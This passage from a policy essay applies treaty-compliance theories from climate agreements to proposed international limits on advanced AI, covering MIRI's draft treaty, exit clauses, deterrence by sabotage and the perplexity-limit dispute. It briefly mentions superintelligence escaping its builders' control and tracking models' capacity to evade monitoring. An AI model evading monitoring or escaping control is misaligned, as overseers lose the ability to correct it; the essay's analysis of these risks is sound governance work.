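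Poor countries can also object that they did little to cause climate change and that a common carbon price would take a larger share of their income. The 1992 climate convention accepts that countries have different responsibilities. The ozone treaty gave poor countries later deadlines and money in response to the same objection. A climate club could do the same, though Nordhaus's basic scheme includes neither.

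### The EU's carbon border levy

No such club exists, but the EU has started to charge for the carbon emitted in making some imports. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. European producers of most of these goods need permits for their emissions, and the levy puts a similar price on imports to keep production from moving abroad.

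The EU's carbon border charges have applied to imports since 1 January 2026, but importers will not start paying them until the first certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The price for imports in the first quarter of 2026 was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide (Carew 2026, *CBAM Certificate Index ends second quarter at €75.28 per tCO2e*). The bills will start small because the EU still gives its own producers many free permits and reduces the levy to match until 2034.

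Importers can deduct from the EU's levy any carbon price the producer paid abroad. If making a tonne of steel emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the full levy at €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide would be €150. If the steelmaker had paid €20 per tonne at home, the importer would deduct €40 and pay €110. A foreign government that taxes carbon can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, lists Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the countries whose carbon prices can count. Only money actually paid is deductible, so free permits and refunded payments do not count.

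Some of these schemes were not a response to the EU's levy. South Korea's carbon market opened in 2015, six years before the European Commission proposed the levy. China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but had planned to add such industries since 2017. Turkey provides the strongest evidence that the levy had an effect. It sells about two fifths of its exports to the EU, and in July 2025 it passed a climate law that created a carbon market, partly to prepare for the levy. Britain is also introducing its own border levy in 2027. *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026) describes its cost as significantly lower than that of the EU's levy. Russia challenged the EU's levy by opening a WTO dispute in May 2025.

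A consultant at EY quoted by Silva (2026), in *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, thinks the European and British levies are already changing who sells steel to whom. But the EU has also been tightening its import quotas, so the levy may not be the main cause. *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags*, from Shanghai Metals Market, describes three pressures on Asian exporters, including the quotas and a shortage of verifiers. A producer that cannot get its emissions verified may have to accept the EU's default figures, which can be higher than its real ones. Even a trade charge therefore works better with some managerial help.

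The levy is not a penalty for breaking a treaty, as a comparison with the other two measures makes clear.

| | What triggers it | How to avoid it | Does it punish a member that breaks its commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal trade limits | Staying outside the treaty | Join | Only if the parties suspend its rights |
| Nordhaus's tariff | A national carbon price below the club's minimum | Adopt the minimum price | Yes, if its price falls below the minimum |
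| EU border levy | Emissions from making the imported good | Emit less, pay a carbon price at home, or sell elsewhere | No |

American steel faces the same European carbon levy whether or not the United States belongs to the Paris Agreement, and a country gets no discount for meeting its pledge. The levy does reduce what a government gains by leaving its exporters' carbon untaxed. But it applies only to covered goods sold to Europe, so a country with both clean and dirty steelworks can send Europe the clean steel and sell the rest elsewhere without cutting its emissions.

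## What the two theories predict for agreements on advanced AI

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. Governments have agreed on principles, definitions and voluntary reports, while researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further. The managerial and enforcement theories have similar implications for these modest agreements but very different ones for the draft treaties.

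### Sharing information and accepting limits

Some AI agreements ask governments or companies to share information or follow common standards. These agreements are often close to coordination games, since regulators gain when a term means the same thing everywhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which uses the definition of an AI system written by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Help and clear drafting should be enough to secure compliance with agreements like this.

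When information is valuable, sharing it becomes a mixed-motive game, in which companies have reasons both to share and to withhold. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. A company that read its rivals' reports but omitted its own worst test results would be better off than one that reported everything.

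An agreement to limit AI would forbid training or deployment that a company or government wants to carry out. Giving that up is a much greater sacrifice than filling in a report, so the two theories disagree about compliance with this kind of agreement.

Britain's plan for its G20 presidency in 2027 has elements of both. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Reporting an incident does a developer little harm beyond embarrassment, but an independent check could delay a profitable release. Britain is seeking this agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Chatham House's *How the UK should push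 for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

### What the existing agreements do about noncompliance

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on how capable a system may be. Parties report periodically to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation. The treaty has no penalties and does not cover national defence.

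The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratify it (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and a month later Albania became the 21st signatory, by the Council of Europe's count. At that point, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no date of entry into force for the EU and no ratification by Canada, Israel or Japan.

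Parties may also choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. An enforcement theorist would call the treaty shallow. A managerial theorist could answer that the ozone treaties began the same way and soon became strict.

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report publicly on their practices through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and 24 had reported by late 2025, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university. The OECD (2026) introduced a revised version of the framework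 in June 2026 and invites companies to update their reports every year.

The only consequence for a company that does not report is its absence from the website. The OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification (CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*). Companies describe their practices in their own words, which UDLAP observes sometimes makes comparison hard. The framework therefore offers transparency without jawboning, the stage at which others examine a doubtful explanation and press for a better one.

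The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further on paper. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Some companies missed the publication deadline and faced no penalty. The companies set the thresholds themselves, so they can keep the second promise by setting lenient ones, as countries can with their national pledges under the Paris Agreement.

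### How limits on AI would differ from limits on emissions

| | Climate | Limits on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Cheaper energy and industry, spread over many years | Possibly a large economic or military lead |
| Speed | New pledges every five years and reports every two | Leads of months between the top countries |
| Reversibility | Later cuts can partly make up for excess emissions | Anyone who holds a trained model can copy it, and later restraint does not remove the copies |
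| Capable states | Dozens of significant emitters | Mainly the United States and China |
| Detection | Fuel statistics, inventories and air samples | Chips and power use reveal large training runs, but better algorithms leave few traces |
| Benefits that others can withhold | Trade, but not a stable climate | Chips and access to models, except from countries that make their own |

The gain from cheating depends heavily on what governments believe. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that fears AI could cause human extinction. MIRI's paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that building a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would endanger everyone, including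 the country that built it, because nobody yet knows how to make one act as people intend.

A government that was certain of this would have no reason to cheat. A treaty would then resemble Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a known threshold, in which nearly all players kept their pledges. But Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training it would take to reach dangerous capabilities. That uncertainty makes a treaty more like the versions of the game with an uncertain threshold, in which most groups failed.

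The small number of capable states makes cooperation easier. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, however much they gain by it. The temptation to forgive a cheat, which makes large, deep climate treaties fragile, would therefore matter less between the United States and China. But the model assumes that everyone sees a violation after one round and that a round of cheating does no lasting harm, and neither is safe to assume for AI.

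An agreement between two countries would also not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

If one country broke the limits, another could retaliate in kind by resuming its own AI development. But a government that had signed because it feared the technology would then be adding to the danger, much as a climate treaty's members would if they burned more coal in response to a violation.

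Chips are a better source of leverage, because exporters can refuse to sell them to one country without harming the rest. Limits on chip sales could serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with nonparties. The threat of losing access to chips is strongest against countries that cannot make advanced ones. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so it has much less left to threaten, but it could offer to relax those restrictions as a reward.

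Slowness is a problem for any AI compliance procedure modelled on the climate treaties. An ordinary case before Kyoto's enforcement branch was supposed to take about 35 weeks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months, or 30 weeks, and reports that builders have completed a frontier AI data centre in around four months. A country that violated an AI agreement might close a lead of that size before a similar branch ruled on its case.

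Inspectors also have some advantages. Scher and colleagues point out that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. A limit on computing power alone would have to be lowered continually, or it would constrain AI development less each year.

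Such a limit also needs to start at the right level. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report. A treaty that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of the Claude models released that year.

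### When cheating stays hidden

The basic punishment condition assumed that a cheat gains for one round before the others respond. Suppose instead that cheating pays g in every round and stays hidden for D rounds. The others then punish forever, and the cheat loses L in each round. (This extension is only an illustration and comes from no published model.) Punishment deters the cheat only when

g ≤ Lδ^D / (1 − δ^D).

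With δ at 0.95, punishment deters cheating that gains up to 19L per round if it stays hidden for one round, up to 4.4L if it stays hidden for four, and up to 1.2L if it stays hidden for twelve. Delay helps the cheater because it can collect g in more rounds and because the punishment starts later, when it counts for less.

A value of 0.95 fits ordinary economic decisions if a round lasts about a year. The illegal CFC-11 production then stayed hidden for about six rounds, which would put the limit at 2.8L. Illegal Soviet whaling lasted about thirty rounds, which would put it at about 0.3L. A secret AI project is unlikely to last thirty years. But a government in a close race may care much more about the next few months than about the next decade. A round could then be as short as a month, and thirty rounds would take only two and a half years.

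AI may also give the cheat a lead that makes punishment impossible, for example by letting it block sabotage or do without foreign chips. Let s be the chance that this happens before the others find out, and let w be what the lead is worth to the cheat in each round afterwards. The condition becomes

g ≤ [(1 − s)L − sw] δ^D / (1 − δ^D).

The table assumes a 5 percent chance of such a lead in each hidden round.

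| Rounds hidden | Chance of a lead before discovery | Largest gain deterred if no lead is possible | If the lead is worth L | If the lead is worth 4L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19L | 17L | 14L |
| 4 | 19% | 4.4L | 2.8L | 0.3L |
| 12 | 46% | 1.2L | 0.1L | None |

In the last case, a government would cheat even if it gained nothing until the lead arrived, because the chance of getting the lead would outweigh the risk of punishment. This happens whenever s is greater than L/(L + w). If the value of the lead is nine times the loss from punishment, s only has to be above 10 percent.

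These numbers strongly support transparency, the managerial remedy, because earlier discovery reduces the cheat's gains, brings punishment sooner and leaves less time to gain a lead. But discovery still deters nobody if L is zero and cheating makes a party better off.

The sign of w matters more than its size. If leaders thought that a superintelligence would probably escape their control, w would be negative, and winning the race would itself be a punishment. Persuading governments of the danger could then do more for compliance than sanctions. This is the strongest case for the transformationalist view that discussion can change what states want, but it depends on evidence that convinces rivals who do not trust each other.

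### What the draft treaties propose

Most people who propose limits on AI want a treaty to enforce them, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Several drafts would create an international agency, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Other proponents prefer to start with a treaty between two countries because it seems more feasible in the short term.

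MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would require very deep cooperation. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring of those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the rules would have banned its training. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on computing power useless.

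The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could check the other's compliance through inspectors and its own intelligence services. Members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while non-members would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If members found a country working towards superintelligence, they would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project.

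MIRI's draft pairs deep commitments with strong penalties, as the enforcement theory recommends. But its penalties are more credible against small countries than against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Either could damage the other with sanctions, but would also do itself great harm, and an attack on the other's data centres could start a war. The central bargain between them would therefore depend largely on each side's fear that the other would resume the race.

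The draft also uses ideas from the transformationalists. Since the political will for a full halt does not exist, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding stricter measures. The plan to start with two powerful members and admit others later resembles the design of the seven environmental agreements that Downs found to be deeper than those open to all from the start. The case for easy first steps is weaker, since an easy start did not build trust in an experiment by Cherry and colleagues.

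Finke studies how an agreement to limit AI should end. The paper assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power used for training, and that none of them can switch off another's data centres. Governments would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. The IMF data suggest that reputation can constrain governments somewhat, but a promise not to restrict payments was much easier to keep than a promise to give up a lead in AI would be.

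The survey covers eight sets of treaties, including the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly specify how one state can leave. Finke recommends a first five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. The idea comes from the 1985 ozone convention, whose members agreed to study the problem before they committed to cuts. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thins, the limits would apply from the first day. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end.

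A member could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. The notice period matches the shortest construction time for a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. It is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 agreements in an earlier study.

The same clause would also help a member that wanted to break out. It could plan its data centres and recruit its researchers before giving notice, then start training lawfully four months later. Canada's exit from Kyoto showed that withdrawal can make a penalty irrelevant. In arms control, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its part in the last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, alleging American violations. But a treaty with no exit might attract fewer members, and Finke warns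 that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

Finke would drop the clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty set clear numerical limits on a technology that was still developing, much as a cap on computing power would. But Downs and colleagues use it as an example of deliberate cheating by capable states, which weakens the case for using it as a model.

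In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe enforcement without a treaty. They argue that major powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects, for example through cyberattacks, and that this vulnerability can deter any of them from trying to dominate the rest. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. They present it as a description of how rivals may behave, not a call to attack anyone.

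Their threat avoids one of Barrett's problems, because a state that stops a dangerous rival may gain from doing so and has little reason to forgive it. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that such deterrence would stop AI permanently, though it could slow the most advanced projects for a while. The threat could also lead to military escalation. If companies made their data centres very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

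| | MIRI's draft | Finke's proposal | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Tracking of chips, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence | Relies on methods developed by others | Each state's own intelligence |
| Assistance | Security and access to AI infrastructure | None proposed | None |
| Penalties | Export controls, sanctions and finally disruption | Mainly loss of reputation | Sabotage, and possibly military attack |
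| How the limits end | When members judge that AI can advance safely | After five years unless extended, with four months' notice for early exit | No treaty to leave |

Other researchers draw on environmental treaties for their provisions on assistance and science, as well as their exit clauses. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the climate convention, the Paris Agreement and the IPCC among its models, in the hope that such precedents can show how to build credible compliance mechanisms for AI. The Paris Agreement's record only partly supports that hope, because reviews under the agreement are slow and cannot consider whether a pledge is adequate.

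*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) prefers the Montreal Protocol and attributes its success to clear scientific agreement, alternative technologies and money for developing countries. The alternative technologies removed much of the temptation to cheat on CFCs, and they would be the hardest of these conditions to reproduce for AI. MIRI's draft would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which could provide some of the profits that companies expect from more general AI. But these systems would not replace a military advantage, so a government that wanted one would still be tempted to cheat.

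### Disputed definitions, false alarms and unequal inspectors

The managerial theory would still explain many breaches of a strict AI treaty. MIRI's draft, for example, bans concentrations of more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department could afford. A laboratory that kept twenty unmonitored might never have heard of the rule, and a letter and a visit would probably be enough to bring it into compliance.

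A ban on research that advances towards superintelligence would be much vaguer than a limit on chips. Two honest governments could disagree about whether a new way of storing a model's memory counts as banned research. An ambitious government could also test the limits of the rule and call the result a misunderstanding, as with the Soviet radars near the border.

Inspectors would also make mistakes. They would need to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, makes this harder because the model spends much of the time generating answers, just as it does for customers. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres, two of which are cheating. If their tests catch 95 percent of violators but also wrongly flag 1 percent of honest sites, they will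 raise about twelve alarms, ten of them false.

Downs's solution was to wait for better evidence and then punish more heavily. For AI, the delay is a problem. In the illustration above, if it lengthened the hidden period from one round to four, the penalty would have to be more than four times as large, even with no chance of a decisive lead. Quick consultation is therefore valuable even to an enforcement theorist, since inspectors who can enter a site within days can clear an honest operator before anyone has to decide on sanctions. Deterrence by sabotage doesn't include this check, so a state that acted on a false alarm might attack a harmless project.

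Few countries could check compliance for themselves. The United States and China have satellites, spies and their own chip experts, but most other members would have to trust those two countries or a shared inspectorate. Many developing countries could not report their use of ozone-destroying chemicals, and a poor country might similarly be unable to trace smuggled chips on its own territory. Money and training would help it trace them.

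However, transparency is riskier for AI than it was for emissions. A greenhouse gas inventory reveals few secrets, but Scher and colleagues accept that inspections of AI facilities risk leaking sensitive information. A government with something to hide could therefore refuse access and give the same reasons as an honest one.

### A dispute over a yardstick

A disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard it would be to choose what to limit, though both are companies and neither has accepted a binding limit of this kind.

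Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

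In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures. But he saw three drawbacks in using the score as a limit. The Chinese report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes them in detail.

First, the score covers only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not later progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same score, yet rated 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but rated lower, at 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on the score would have stopped the weaker model first.

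Second, a developer could change its training to make the score look worse without making the model less capable. Third, a limit on the initial stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions.

Another difficulty is that models read text in pieces called tokens, and developers divide text into tokens differently, so their models' errors per token aren't directly comparable. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its errors per token look lower. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 210, but the first divides it into 250 tokens and the second into 300. Their errors per token are 0.84 and 0.70. Pachocki expects major new abilities when this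 number, the logarithm of perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A common limit at 0.70 would therefore stop the second model but not the first, even though they predict the passage equally well.

The managerial theory explains the problem of units well, because the ambiguity is honest and experts could remove most of it by measuring error per character. Kaplan's second and third objections are about incentives. A precise rule would shift effort to whatever it left out, as happened when "voluntary restraint agreements" got round the ban on import quotas. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model trained without the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be useful as part of a wider set of measures.

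Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's abilities after all its training, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would close some gaps but create more measurements to argue about. By Downs's test for accidental ambiguity, the companies should settle on a measure fairly quickly if they mainly disagree about technique, but the talks will stall if they disagree because each measure would slow one of them more than the other.

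A government could fine a company that broke an agreed limit, but no comparable authority exists above the United States and China. An agreement that worked between companies in one country could therefore still fail between states.

### How far the climate record carries over

A climate treaty can tolerate some violations, because no single country's excess emissions in one year determine how warm the planet becomes. If one secret training run could produce an uncontrollable system or a decisive lead, 95 percent compliance with an AI agreement would not be enough. The "acceptable level" of compliance would have to be far higher, as Chayes and Chayes predicted for treaties in which national security is at stake.

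The climate record also comes from agreements with nearly two hundred members, many of them poor. A small treaty between major powers would be closer to arms control, where governments can less easily blame violations on incapacity. They would have to supervise a limited number of companies and data centres instead of millions of cars and boilers. But the nuclear precedent is imperfect too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the common criticisms that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that nothing has united governments about AI risk as the bombing of Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons.

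Where progress in AI depends more on algorithms than on chips, biological weapons may be the better comparison, because a state can develop them in ordinary-looking laboratories. The 1972 convention banned them but set up no inspections, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that his country had violated it. The violation is hard to explain by unclear rules or a lack of capacity, as the managerial theory would, because the convention is at least as clear as most climate rules and the country had plenty of scientists.

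### Predictions that events could refute

| | Managerial theory | Enforcement theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who withholds safety reports? | Small developers and poor governments, until they receive help | Well-funded developers with damaging results |
| What happens to a strict limit that has good inspections but no credible penalty? | Members keep it, and most breaches are mistakes | A capable member cheats or leaves, or the members loosen the limit until it constrains nobody |
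| When do breaches become more common? | After the rules change or inexperienced members join | When a rival catches up or a breakthrough makes cheating more valuable |
| How do disputes over definitions end? | Quickly, once experts have shared the facts | Slowly, if the definition decides who has to stop |

The enforcement theory would be hard to defend if the United States and China accepted a limit that stopped training they had already planned, and kept to it for several years even though each would have gained by cheating and neither could credibly punish the other. To make this a fair test, researchers would have to estimate the gains from cheating and list the possible penalties in advance. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could always claim afterwards that both countries had complied because they feared some loss of reputation.

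The managerial theory allows for a few egregious cases, so one secret project would not refute it. It would be refuted if several rich states with skilled inspectors exceeded a clear limit after they had received enough time and any help they had asked for, because ambiguity and incapacity could not explain that pattern. The theory would then fail in the area where a failure could do the most harm.

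If governments never adopt a strict limit, there will be no direct test of either theory's prediction about limits. Their refusal would fit the enforcement theory, which predicts that governments will avoid deep commitments nobody can enforce, but they might also refuse because they doubt the danger.

The British proposal offers an earlier, smaller test. If the G20 adopts the Manchester Compact in 2027, both theories predict that incident reporting will survive the negotiations. Independent safety checks are a better test of the two theories because they could delay a leading company's best model. The enforcement theory predicts that if refusing the checks has no consequences, governments will make them optional or companies will avoid them when a release is most valuable. The managerial theory predicts that developers will accept the checks once governments have agreed on clear tests and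 trained enough people to run them.
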